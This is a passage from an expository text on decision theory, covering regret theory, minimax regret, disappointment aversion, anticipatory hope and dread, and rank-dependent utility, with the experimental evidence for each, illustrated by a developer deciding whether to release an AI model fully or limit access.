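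Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, derive the general conditions under which regret explains the paradox for independent lotteries. Regret must favour the certain option in the first of Allais's choices, and the largest difference must count for more than its two parts counted separately. In the release problem the second condition is Q(100) > Q(80) + Q(20), which holds because 10,000 exceeds 6,800 by 3,200. The gap between the two sums, 260.8 − (−24) = 284.8, is 0.089 times this excess. With a linear Q, both the excess and the gap are zero.

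A reader could imagine Allais's gambles as separate lotteries, so regret may explain some people's answers to his problem. That explanation fails for a release decision in which the same outside event would occur whatever the developer did, but it can still work if the developer is unsure whether the risks are shared. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability λ that the risks in version B are independent, perhaps because a full release would change what rivals build and when, and that otherwise the outside event is common to both options. The sum is then −24 + 284.8λ, which is positive once λ exceeds about 0.084. With this strongly curved Q, a small probability of independence is therefore enough to reverse the choice.

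The calculation also shows which axioms regret theory violates. The theory satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle when applied to two options, because a state in which they give the same outcome contributes Q(0) = 0. It violates the further premise that Savage needed against Hagen, that rearranging the tickets without changing the probabilities makes no difference. Suppose that version B is rearranged as Hagen proposed, so that limited access yields M on tickets 1 to 11, while full release yields G on tickets 91 to 100 instead of tickets 2 to 11. The sum then becomes 0.10 × 10,000 − 0.11 × 6,400 = 296, and the developer should release. Savage's ticket argument cannot persuade such a developer, because their choice depends on how the tickets are arranged.

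Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan note that people follow expected utility more often when they see Allais's gambles in columns with the common outcome set apart, and infer that those people were not using regret. This does not follow if people read the columns as states that both options share, because regret theory then predicts the consistent answers that experimenters observe.

Regret would be hard to identify by watching the developer choose. A regret-averse developer is indifferent between M and a gamble on G or D when the chance p of G satisfies p × 400 = (1 − p) × 6,400, which makes p about 0.94. The usual way of measuring utility would therefore assign M a utility of 94 instead of 80, and an expected-utility maximiser with that utility also limits access in both versions. To find out whether regret affects the choice, an adviser has to ask the developer or vary which outcomes occur together.

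### Preferences that run in a circle

Regret theory also permits violations of transitivity. Because the value of an option depends on the alternative, a person can prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested for such cycles with gambles like these, with prizes in pounds.

| Gamble | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.3 |
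|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 7.50 | 7.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If value equals money and Q(x) = x² for gains, B beats A by 2.375, C beats B by 0.425, and A beats C by 7.6. Gamble A's drawback compared with B is that it sometimes pays £4.50 less, but it sometimes pays £5 more than C and never pays more than £2 less than C.

Regret aversion allows a cycle in this direction but rules out the reverse cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the first column, A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C. The large gap between A and C counts for more than the two smaller gaps together, so the comparisons of A with B, B with C, and C with A have a negative total. The other columns have negative totals for the same reason, so the three comparisons also add up to less than zero across all columns. At least one of them must therefore be negative, but the reverse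 cycle requires that none are.

Regret theory predicts cycles in one direction. If cycles came from inattention or indifference between the gambles, both directions should be equally common. Loomes and colleagues gave 200 people pairwise choices from five sets of three gambles and paid out on one randomly chosen question. They put the questions about most sets on a single sheet and let participants change their answers, which should have reduced accidental cycles. Cycles occurred only in the predicted direction for 98 participants, only in the reverse direction for 19, and in both directions for 11, while 72 had none. For the gambles in the table, which 100 of the participants saw, there were 28 predicted cycles and one reverse cycle.

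The difference was in the predicted direction for all ten sets of gambles, but it was not statistically significant for three of them. A rival explanation, known as event-splitting, is that people give an outcome more weight when it appears in two columns than in one. Sugden and Chris Starmer had found in 1993 that event-splitting could explain a substantial part of the earlier evidence for regret. In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998) they repeated the original experiments, found the same asymmetry, and concluded that event-splitting did not cause it. Steven Humphrey argued that their data did not rule out event-splitting as the reason cycles were more common under some displays than others.

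Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) used a more demanding test. They first measured each participant's regret and then constructed choices that should have made that person cycle. They found very little evidence of cycles, although their participants did depart from expected utility in other ways. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if regret causes cycles, tailored tests should find more of them than tests that give everyone the same gambles.

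Cycles also matter to advisers, because the order in which a board compares its options can determine its choice. A board with the preferences in the example that compared two options at a time would end up with C if it started with A and B, but with A if it started with B and C. A standard argument for transitivity adds that someone could exploit a person with these preferences, who would pay a little to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and so end up with the original option and less money. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended the theory to choices among more than two options and showed that, under this extension, a person with cyclic preferences between pairs need not keep trading forever or lose everything. This answers the threat of ruin, but a board that can only consider two options at a time still has no guidance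 on which pair to compare first.

### Finding out about the rejected option

The calculations so far assume that the developer will learn what the rejected option would have yielded. People often do not learn this, and they may choose an option partly to avoid learning it. Consider a choice between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Taking the $40 also rules out regret if nobody then tosses the coin, but either choice can lead to regret if somebody will toss it anyway.

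Experiments support the idea that expected feedback affects choices. Zeelenberg and colleagues found evidence of this with lotteries in the 1990s, and Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay found it in 2007 with auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose someone who values an item at $50 bids $30 and loses. If the auctioneer announces that the winning bid was $35, the loser learns that a slightly higher bid would have earned nearly $15. Bidders who expect such an announcement if they lose have a reason to bid more, and average bids differed significantly with the feedback that bidders expected.

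A full release reveals whether the model is safe in wide use, but limited access may never reveal it. Suppose that Q(x) = x² consists of the difference in value, x, plus a felt regret of x² − x for whoever chose the worse option. The +400 for the safe state then consists of 20 points of value and 380 points of regret that the developer avoids by releasing. If a developer who limits access will never learn that the model was safe, they will not feel this regret, so the 380 points are removed. The sum falls from −24 to 0.10 × 20 − 0.01 × 6,400 = −62.

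The case for limiting access is more than twice as strong, even though the model and its risks haven't changed. The case can also weaken if a rival is about to release a very similar model, because the developer will then find out how a release would have gone and lose much of the protection from regret. A developer who wants to be guided by the risks to users has good reason to be suspicious of felt regret, because it depends on this feedback.

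### Tests of the theory

Regret aversion can also lead people to choose a gamble with plainly worse chances, which expected utility theory rules out. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1992) tested this with a pair of gambles, and Herweg and colleagues later used a version of the pair. The original gambles, in pounds, were as follows:

| Gamble | Probability 0.18 | Probability 0.20 | Probability 0.42 | Probability 0.20 |
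|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Worse | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Both gambles pay £10 with a 20% chance. The better one pays £3 with a 42% chance and the worse one with a 38% chance, and otherwise they pay nothing. But the worse gamble pays £10 when the better one pays nothing, while the better gamble pays £10 when the worse one pays £3. With Q(x) = x² for gains, the worse gamble comes out ahead by 8.04. Herweg and colleagues report that 42% of the 90 participants chose it.

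The theory predicted this odd choice in advance, which is a striking success. A simpler explanation is that some participants missed that one gamble has worse chances, which takes some work to see in this layout. The violations disappeared in Herweg and colleagues' plainer display, which lists each gamble's prizes in order with their probabilities. That display should weaken regret, but it also makes the worse gamble obvious, so the result fits both explanations.

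Evidence from other displays is mixed. Battalio and colleagues (1990) and Harless (1992) found that regret effects shrank greatly when they described gambles in words instead of arranging them in a grid of states. Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference between a grid and a verbal description that contained the same information. Their ordered list, however, raised the share of participants who violated transitivity from 28% to 45%. The list hid the comparisons between outcomes, so it should have made violations rarer if regret caused most of them.

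The same experiment helps show how much of this is noise. Under the ordered list, testing whether people treat equivalent gambles alike amounted to asking them the same question twice. About 27% of participants still gave different answers at least once, compared with 40% when the layout gave them a possible reason to. Regret could explain the difference between those figures, but hardly the whole 40%. Regret also gives no reason to answer identical questions differently, yet 71% of the clear violations under the ordered list counted as intentional.

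Regret aversion also implies strict preferences between gambles that offer the same chances of the same prizes. Suppose that three tickets are equally likely and one gamble pays £1, £2 and £3 on them while another pays £2, £3 and £1. The second pays £1 more on two tickets and £2 less on the third. If Q is convex, the one large difference outweighs the two small ones, so the person should prefer the first gamble. Loomes and colleagues found no such preference in the 1992 experiment, and choices between equivalent gambles agreed fully with expected utility. Loewenfeld and Zheng ran a similar test in 2023 and also found evidence against the theory. If anything, their results suggested that large differences count less than proportionately.

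These tests are probably fairer than those with unequal chances, because nobody can fail them by overlooking that one gamble is worse. They also test the theory more directly, since the options differ only in which outcomes coincide.

Another approach is to measure Q itself, which Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue did in 2010, finding support for the theory. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023), in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain*, repeated this online with about 1,000 people. They first found a series of amounts separated by what each participant regarded as equal steps in value. They then found how large a gain at one probability had to be to balance a one-step gain at another probability. For example, a gain with a probability of 1/4 must count three times as much as a one-step gain with a probability of 3/4 to balance it. This requires a gain of three steps if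 Q is linear, but only √3, or about 1.7, steps if Q(x) = x².

The averages gave some support to a convex Q, but most individuals did not fit it, and many fitted a concave one better. The results were similar for participants who chose between medical treatments for an imagined illness, with life expectancy at stake instead of money. A serious weakness of the data is that Andersson and colleagues excluded 531 of 986 participants for failing comprehension questions or giving implausible answers. Even so, the finding makes it risky to assume that a given decision-maker is averse to regret in the theory's sense just because the average person seems to be.

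### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed a rule that uses opportunity loss and doesn't depend on a theory of feelings. The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible opportunity loss, across all states, is smallest. In the release problem, the opportunity losses are the same in both versions.

| State | Full release | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 0 | 0 |
| No outside event, model safe in wide use | 0 | 20 |
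| No outside event, model unsafe in wide use | 80 | 0 |
| Maximum | 80 | 20 |

Minimax regret therefore limits access in both A and B. Like regret theory with a shared outside event, it does not produce the Allais pattern.

Minimax regret departs from expected utility because it compares only the maximum regret of each option and ignores probabilities. The expected opportunity loss is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 for full release and 0.10 × 20 = 2 for limited access, and choosing the lower figure is the same as maximising expected utility. Under minimax regret, limited access would still be chosen if the chance that the model is unsafe fell from 1% to one in a million. Under regret theory with Q(x) = x², full release would be chosen once that chance fell below 0.625%, holding the chance of a safe release at 10%.

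Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody knows them. Under expected utility, full release is better in this problem if the model is more than four times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Experts who disagree about whether the odds are ten to one or two to one will therefore disagree about the decision, but minimax regret lets them act without agreeing on the odds. The rule doesn't always favor caution. If a good release had a value of 170 instead of 100, the maximum regret would be 90 for limiting access and 80 for releasing, so the rule would recommend release.

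The rule still requires a list of states and a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, and these can be as hard to agree on as probabilities. Because every state counts equally, a far-fetched one can determine the choice. Suppose someone adds a state in which full release leads to G by giving outside researchers the means to prevent an accident, while limited access leads to D. The maximum loss from limiting access rises to 100, and the rule now favours release however unlikely that state is. A developer who uses the rule must somehow exclude remote possibilities, and it is hard to see how to do that without at least rough probabilities.

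Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the developer could also publish the model for anyone to download and modify. If the outside event occurs, the result is the same as before. Otherwise, publication is worth 180 if the model is safe and −100 if it is not, on a scale that now extends beyond G and D.

| Option | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if the model is unsafe | Maximum |
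|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Full release | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Limited access | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The rule selects limited access over full release when those are the only two options, but switches to full release when publication is added, even though it rejects publication itself and nothing about the other two options has changed. One can defend this as a description of feelings, since a person may well feel more regret when they could have had a better outcome. It is harder to defend as advice, because anyone who wanted a full release could get it by adding a reckless proposal to the agenda, without ever expecting the board to accept it.

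## Disappointment and hope

Disappointment can explain why a developer would limit access in version A of the release problem but release in version B. People feel disappointed when the result is worse than the chosen option led them to expect. In version A the developer expects things to go fairly well, so an accident comes as a shock, while in version B the developer expects trouble from the start. Regret comes from comparing the chosen option with a rejected one, so it cannot explain the different choices when both options share the outside event. Hope and dread, which people feel while the result is still uncertain, can also affect the choice, and hope can lead someone to turn down useful information.

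### Disappointment and elation

Disappointment is the pain felt when the chosen option turns out worse than expected, and elation is the pleasure felt when it turns out better. Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed that people will pay a premium to avoid possible disappointment. In an example from the 1988 reprint, an employee who receives a $5,000 bonus is delighted if she expected nothing and disappointed if she expected $10,000.

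Someone can be disappointed without having anything to regret. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) describes two gambles that each pay $100 on average and both pay $50 in one state. A person who gets the $50 may well be disappointed, but the other gamble would have paid the same. The two emotions also feel different. When Zeelenberg and his co-authors asked people to recall an intense experience of either disappointment or regret, those recalling disappointment reported feeling more powerless, and those recalling regret felt more strongly that they should have known better.

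### A simple disappointment rule

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, treated disappointment and elation as changes to the basic utility of an outcome. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, state the model as follows. If an option has expected utility μ, an outcome with basic utility u gives a total satisfaction of u + D(u − μ). The function D is zero at zero and rises with the difference, so it is negative for disappointments and positive for elations. The value of the option is the average of this total:

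V = μ + E[D(u − μ)]

If D is proportional to the difference, it has no effect on choices, because the average distance above a mean equals the average distance below it. In the simplest form of D that does affect choices, each point of disappointment lowers an option's value more than each point of elation raises it. If k is the excess, an option's value is its expected utility minus k times its expected shortfall below its own mean.

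In an example from Bell, a coin toss pays $2,000 or nothing, and the alternative is $950 for certain. If utility equals money, the toss has a mean of $1,000 and an expected shortfall of $500, so its value under the rule is 1,000 − 500k. The certain $950 is better whenever k exceeds 0.1.

With k = 0.8, the release problem gives these values.

| Version and option | Expected utility | Expected shortfall | Value |
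|---|---|---|---|
| A, full release | 81.2 | 1.88 | 79.7 |
| A, limited access | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B, full release | 10 | 9.00 | 2.8 |
| B, limited access | 8.8 | 7.83 | 2.53 |

The developer limits access in A and releases in B, which is the Allais pattern. The two options share the outside event, but it no longer cancels because each option is judged against its own mean. In version B, the rival's accident falls 10 points below the mean after a full release and 8.8 points below it after limited access. The rule therefore violates Savage's sure-thing principle. It does satisfy the premise that regret theory violates, because rearranging the tickets without changing the probabilities leaves every mean and shortfall the same.

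The pattern appears for any k between about 0.64 and 1.03. Values above 1 are hard to defend, because the rule can then rank a chance of something good below no chance at all. With k = 1.2, a gamble with a 10% chance of G and a 90% chance of D has a value of −0.8, which is worse than D for certain.

A k of 0.8 is a strong but not absurd aversion to disappointment. For sums small enough that utility is nearly proportional to money, someone with this k would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $10 unless they could win more than about $23. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) observe that models that take the reference point from the chosen gamble imply substantial aversion to any risk, however small. The same figure may not apply to a board deciding on a release.

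### Which disappointments count

Under the simple rule, more than half of the expected shortfall from full release in version A comes, awkwardly, from the regulator's restriction, which yields M. The developer expected 81.2 and gets 80, a disappointment of only 1.2 points, but this outcome has a probability of 89%. Disappointment from the accident contributes less, reducing the value of release by 0.65, which alone would not outweigh release's lead of 1.2.

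As a result, the developer would release if they knew that no outside event would occur. Release would then offer a 10/11 chance of G, worth 84.3, compared with 80 for limited access. But if there is also an 89% chance that a regulator imposes limited access whatever the developer does, release becomes the worse choice. This is not what people usually mean when they say that certainty matters to them.

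One remedy is to let large disappointments count more than proportionally, which the general model allows. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.02 times the square of each shortfall. The regulator's restriction then lowers the value of release by only 0.03 in version A, compared with 1.32 for the accident.

The economist Faruk Gul offered another remedy by changing the reference point. In his model, an outcome disappoints if it is worse than the option's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome the person finds exactly as good as the option. The value V of an option is the number at which the expected excess above V equals (1 + β) times the expected shortfall below it. Gul (1991) gave the model an axiomatic basis, with expected utility as the special case β = 0, and identified Allais's pattern with positive β. In version A, M is no longer a disappointment, because full release is worth slightly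 less than M to a developer who prefers limited access. With the utilities of the release problem, the pattern requires β above 1.5. If M had a utility of 90 instead of 80, the pattern would appear for any β between about 0.11 and 10.

The next table applies all three rules to four situations. In each cell, the first number is the value of full release and the second is the value of limited access.

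| Situation | Proportional, k = 0.8 | Squared, weight 0.02 | Gul, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 79.7, 80 | 79.9, 80 | 79.6, 80 |
| Version B | 2.80, 2.53 | 8.20, 7.42 | 3.57, 3.17 |
| No outside event | 84.3, 80 | 75.9, 80 | 76.9, 80 |
| Outside event leads to G | 98.2, 96.2 | 97.04, 97.10 | 97.1, 94.6 |

The third row shows a property of Gul's model called betweenness, which means that a mixture of two options is never better than both or worse than both. Full release in version A is a mixture of M and the 10/11 chance of G. Under the proportional rule, the chance of G is worth 84.3 and M is worth 80, but the mixture is worth only 79.7. Gul's model rules this out, which is a point in its favor as advice. It may not be a point in its favor as a description of how people choose, since Chauveau and Nalpas cite experiments by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho in 1994 that found extensive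 violations of betweenness.

The fourth row reflects a disagreement about what makes a gamble disappointing. Suppose the outside event would lead to G whatever the developer did, perhaps because another laboratory finds a way to make such models safe. Limited access then has an 11% chance of M and full release a 1% chance of D, with G otherwise. Gul explained the common-ratio effect by the probability of disappointment. On this account, an option that is unlikely to disappoint loses more when mixed with something bad. By the same reasoning, mixing with something good should also hurt the safer option, because M becomes a disappointment next to G. Chauveau and Nalpas, following Simon Grant and Atsushi Kajii, think this is counterintuitive, because someone who expected G would be mildly disappointed by M but terribly disappointed by an accident.

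They seem right about this case, where only the squared rule limits access, and by a very small margin. If disappointment should count at all, its size should count as well as its probability. But a more flexible D makes the theory harder to test, because the general model lets D take many shapes, whereas Gul's version adds a single number to expected utility.

### Changing what one expects

Expectations can change before the final result. Chan and Toyoizumi (2021), in *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation*, use the example of a strong sports team that falls behind by halfway. Its supporters are disappointed at that point, but less disappointed by a final loss because they have already lowered their expectations. In their model, people compare each outcome with the option's own mean, update the mean at each stage and add up the surprises. The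 basic version reproduces several of Kahneman and Tversky's results without distorting any probabilities.

This kind of updating matters in the release problem. Suppose the developer in version B first learns whether the outside event has occurred and only later learns whether the model is safe. After a full release, news that the event has not occurred raises the mean from 10 to 90.9, so an accident that follows is far more disappointing than it would have been at the start. Applying the simple rule at each stage and adding the results lowers the value of full release from 2.8 to 2.15. Limited access stays at 2.53 because M is certain once the event is ruled out. In version A, full release falls to 79.6 and limited access stays at 80. The developer now limits access in both versions, so the Allais pattern disappears.

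The order of the news has changed, but the outcomes and their probabilities have not. Bell had already suggested that people may be sensitive to how a lottery is resolved. Such sensitivity is a reason for suspicion in a release decision, because whoever schedules the announcements could affect what the board prefers.

People can also lower their expectations on purpose. In a study that Zeelenberg and colleagues describe, psychology students took a test and estimated their scores straight afterwards and again just before learning the result. Their second estimates were lower, but only if the experimenters had told them that the test predicted success as a psychologist. Students who thought it predicted success as a lawyer had little reason to protect themselves from disappointment. Other people avoid disappointment by forming vaguer expectations or persuading themselves that the prize is not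 so desirable.

Expecting the worst protects people from disappointment, but it also takes away the pleasure of looking forward to something good. For an organization, a more serious problem is that a developer who protects themselves by lowering their estimate of how well a release will go may put that estimate into the risk analysis. The analysis would then count the same fear twice, once as a lower probability of success and again as a penalty for disappointment.

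Direct evidence that anticipated disappointment changes choices is scarcer than the number of models might suggest. In *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) designed an experiment to measure the separate effects of regret and disappointment. Yet in 2000 Zeelenberg and colleagues found virtually no research focused on how disappointment affects decisions. They had better evidence that it affects how people feel about results, since two studies from 1997 found that satisfaction depended on both prior expectations and what the rejected option would have yielded. David Gill and Victoria Prowse later reported evidence of disappointment aversion from a competition in which people worked for a prize. These findings make disappointment a plausible motive, but they do not show how large k is for any particular decision-maker.

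### Hope and dread while the result is open

Disappointment influences a choice because the person predicts how she will feel afterwards. Hope and dread are feelings she has now about the future. Hope is pleasure that a good outcome is still possible, and dread is distress that a bad one is.

Hope differs from optimism, though the two are easy to confuse. An optimist overestimates the probability of a good outcome, or gives it more weight in the decision than its probability warrants. A hopeful developer can accept that G has only a 10% chance and still enjoy the prospect. Better evidence about the odds should correct the optimist's mistake, which the hopeful developer has not made. *The Psychology of Hope*, a thesis in psychology, distinguishes hope from optimism in cases where an event is possible but not probable. However, *Examining the Affective and Temporal Dimensions of the Positive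 Affect-Work Attitude Relationships* (Tombaugh, Mayfield and Wooten, 2011) defines hope as a positive expectancy directed towards a goal, which is much closer to optimism.

The psychologist Lola Lopes used "hope" in another sense in her 1987 chapter *Between Hope and Fear*, which explains risky choices by two factors. The first is whether a person attends more to the worst outcomes (security) or the best ones (potential). The second is the person's aspiration level, a result that her situation makes her want to reach. These factors can conflict, as when a cautious person needs a large gain that only a gamble can provide.

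Aspiration alone cannot produce the Allais pattern. If the developer needs at least M, limited access is one percentage point more likely to reach it in both versions (100% against 99% in version A, and 11% against 10% in version B). A developer who needs G would choose full release both times. The developer's choices differ between A and B only if they weigh security more heavily when limited access guarantees M. That weight depends on how much attention they give the worst outcomes, and doesn't require them to feel pleasure or distress while waiting.

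In 2001, the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility to include a person's feelings before she learns the outcome. In their theory, called psychological expected utility, these feelings depend on her beliefs about what may happen. She still maximizes an expected value, but it covers both these feelings and the final outcomes.

Hope for G adds the same amount to the value of full release in versions A and B, because full release gives a 10% chance of G in both and limited access gives none. Dread of an accident can affect the two versions differently. Suppose that dread of an accident with probability p subtracts 15√p points, so that a small risk causes distress far out of proportion to its probability.

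| Version | Dread, full release | Dread, limited access | Full release minus limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 0 | 1.2 − 1.50 = −0.30 |
| B | 14.23 | 14.15 | 1.2 − 0.08 = +1.12 |

Raising the risk from zero to 1% adds a new worry, while raising it from 89% to 90% hardly changes an existing one. The developer therefore limits access in A and releases in B. This explanation fits what people seem to mean by saying that an accident may well happen anyway better than disappointment does. It also applies to cases like Morlat's, where both options carry some risk, because going from 1% to 2% adds more dread than going from 49% to 50%.

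Choices based on such feelings can be unstable. *Anticipatory Utility*, a page on Caplin's research, notes that anticipatory feelings may lead to time inconsistency, as in version A. Three months before a planned launch, the developer expects to lose 1.5 points to dread and so plans to limit access. By the launch date, those three months have passed. If the result will be known almost at once, full release leads by 1.2 again and the developer has a reason to abandon the plan. A developer who foresees this will also find it hard to stop dreading the accident, because they do not expect to follow the plan.

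Hope may also affect how much risk people want to take. In *The role of hope in financial risk seeking*, Reimann, Nenkov and colleagues ran four experiments on decisions such as gambling, bidding and investing for retirement. More hopeful people took fewer financial risks when the outcome they hoped for was not threatened, but more when it was. If the same applies to releases, more hopeful developers would be more cautious in version A, where a tolerable result is nearly certain, and take more risk in version B, where an accident is likely. This would again be the Allais pattern, although developers' hopes may affect their decisions differently from private investors'.

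### Turning down a free test

Suppose someone offers the developer in version A a free, perfectly accurate test that reveals which state will occur. The developer could then release the model if it is safe and limit access if it is unsafe, replacing the 1% chance of D with a 1% chance of M. Expected utility would rise by 0.8, from 81.2 to 82.0, so a developer who cares only about outcomes should take the test.

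The test also ends the period of hope. If a developer values that period at over 0.8 more than the pleasure they expect from the test's result, they would prefer not to learn the result.

Hope gives the developer a reason to wait rather than test only if a small chance of G provides more than a proportional share of the pleasure of anticipating G. If the pleasure is proportional to the chance, testing leaves the average unchanged, because the developer exchanges 10% of the full pleasure for a 10% chance of all of it. Suppose instead that the pleasure during the waiting period is 4√p points, where p is the chance of G. Without the test, the developer enjoys 1.26 points of hope. With it, the developer has a 10% chance of learning that G will occur, which is worth 4 points, and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 0.40. The loss of 0.86 slightly exceeds the test's value of 0.8, so the developer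 declines the test.

Dread can be a reason to accept the test. In version A, the test removes any chance of an accident, so a developer who would otherwise have released and worried about one has the relief from that worry as an extra reason to accept. Such a developer refuses only if hope outweighs both the 0.8 and the relief.

A narrower test avoids most of the conflict. Suppose the outside event is equally likely whether or not the model is safe, and the test reveals only whether it is safe. The developer can use this result in the same way, so expected utility still rises to 82.0. But a developer who learns that the model is safe still does not know whether the regulator will step in, and can keep hoping for G, which has an 11% chance. Average hope falls from 1.26 to 1.21, a loss of about 0.06, and the developer should now accept the test. When hope is the obstacle, an adviser can often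 do more by limiting what a test reveals than by arguing about the value of information. Caplin's research on AIDS policy similarly addresses fear through a testing scheme designed around people's reluctance to be tested.

There is evidence that people sometimes prefer not to know. In *Hope*, Chew and Ho (1994) defined hope as enjoying a delay in the resolution of uncertainty and tested several theories of such preferences. Their data favored a theory in which people value present and future uncertainty separately, with independence relaxed for future uncertainty. Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff reported in 2017 that some participants would pay to avoid a herpes test, and that three times as many avoided the test for the more feared type of the virus. In another of their experiments, however, people were more willing to pay for early news of a lottery result when the prize was larger, which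 is the opposite of what one would expect if people generally liked to prolong their hopes.

Refusing a test can also reflect optimism. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2013 that few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test before they have symptoms, although it is accurate and costs little. Untested people also tended to plan retirement and make other such decisions as if they did not have the disease. A person who accepts the odds and merely prefers not to know would still prepare for bad news, so hope alone does not explain those plans. People can also refuse information without any such feeling, because decision rules that give extra weight to certain probabilities can lead to the same choice.

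These findings concern individuals. Tombaugh and colleagues studied hope at work, but they linked it to attitudes such as job satisfaction, which reveals little about whether a hopeful board would refuse a safety test. Board members may hope for different things, and the people who decide may not be the ones who spend months waiting for the result. An organization can also refuse a test for reasons unrelated to hope, such as fear of legal liability if it releases a model after a bad result. The narrower test could help separate these motives. A board that wants to keep hoping should accept a test that reveals only whether the model is safe, while one that fears liability should refuse it because it does not want that result on record.

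## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A developer could limit access in version A of the release problem and release fully in version B because they think the worst outcomes should get more weight than their probabilities, not because they expect to feel regret, disappointment or dread. Rank-dependent utility turns this idea into a decision rule. Economists first used it to describe how people choose, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later defended a version of it as a standard of rationality.

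### Weighting outcomes by rank

Such a rule can't simply replace each outcome's probability p with a weight such as p², because it would then rank some options above plainly better ones. An option that yields a utility of 80 for certain would have a value of 80, but an option with equal chances of 80 and 81 would have a value of 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 81 = 40.25, although it cannot turn out worse. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory transformed probabilities one at a time, so they had to add an editing stage in which people discard plainly worse options.

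The economist John Quiggin removed the problem in 1982 by transforming the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. For full release in version A, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best: D (0), M (80), G (100).
2. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which is 0.
3. Find each improvement over the outcome below it, and the probability of getting at least that far. M is 80 better than D, and the chance of M or better is 0.99. G is 20 better than M, and its chance is 0.10.
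4. Apply a function r to each of these probabilities, multiply by the improvement, and add the results.

If r(p) = p, the total is 0.99 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 81.2, which is the expected utility. If r(p) = p², the total is 0.9801 × 80 + 0.01 × 20 = 78.6. In general, for outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, with Pᵢ as the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ, the value of an option is

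V = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ)(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summing from i = 2 to n.

The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls, so a better chance of a good outcome never makes an option worse. A convex r, such as p², shifts weight towards the worse outcomes, and a concave r, such as √p, shifts it towards the better ones. If r is 0 for every probability below 1, only the worst possible outcome counts.

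| Version and option | Expected utility | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A, full release | 81.2 | 78.6 |
| A, limited access | 80 | 80 |
| B, full release | 10 | 1.00 |
| B, limited access | 8.8 | 0.97 |

A developer with this r shows the Allais pattern. Because r squares probabilities, the value of an option is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. For a full release in version B, both draws yield G with a probability of 1 in 100, so the value is 1.

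The pattern arises because the same 1% risk has a different rank in the two versions. In both versions, limiting access gives up a 10% chance of getting G instead of M, a loss of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and replaces a 1% chance of D with M. In version A, this replacement raises the chance of at least M from 0.99 to 1, a gain of (1 − 0.9801) × 80 = 1.59. In version B, it raises that chance from 0.10 to 0.11, a gain of only (0.0121 − 0.01) × 80 = 0.17. Under expected utility, the loss is 2 and the gain is 0.8 in both versions.

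Only moderate caution has this effect. If r(p) is a power of p, the pattern requires an exponent between about 1.29 and 2.34. Below that range the developer releases in both versions, and above it they limit access in both. An exponent of 2 is already quite cautious. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out in *Risk writ large* that someone with r(p) = p² who values each dollar equally would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Mogensen (2022) writes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak suggests it is close to the limit of what is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.58, at which the developer limits access in both versions.

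Power functions cannot explain the common-ratio effect. Dividing two chances of winning by four multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With r(p) = p², a developer who knew that no outside event would occur would therefore release, as in version B, because a 10/11 chance of G is worth 82.6. But the same developer limits access in version A, where a regulator will probably impose limited access anyway. The simple disappointment rule had the same awkward consequence, and with k = 1 it gives the same values as r(p) = p² for options with two outcomes. Other functions, such as the average of p and p², can produce Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pattern.

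As with regret, the usual way of measuring utility would overstate M. If r(p) = p², an adviser who assumed expected utility would record M as 89.4 instead of 80, because 0.894² is 0.8.

### Prospect theory and Buchak's theory

Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank-dependent weights in 1992, in cumulative prospect theory. Here people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have or expect. They weight gains and losses separately, working outwards from the reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In a simple form, the value of an option is

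V = Σ w⁺(Pᵢ)(v(gᵢ) − v(gᵢ₋₁)) − λ Σ w⁻(Qⱼ)(v(lⱼ) − v(lⱼ₋₁)).

The gᵢ are the possible gains in increasing order, starting from g₀ = 0, and Pᵢ is the chance of gaining at least gᵢ. The lⱼ and Qⱼ are defined the same way for the sizes of the losses. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ usually exaggerate small chances of extreme gains and losses, which is consistent with people buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Loss aversion means λ is greater than 1.

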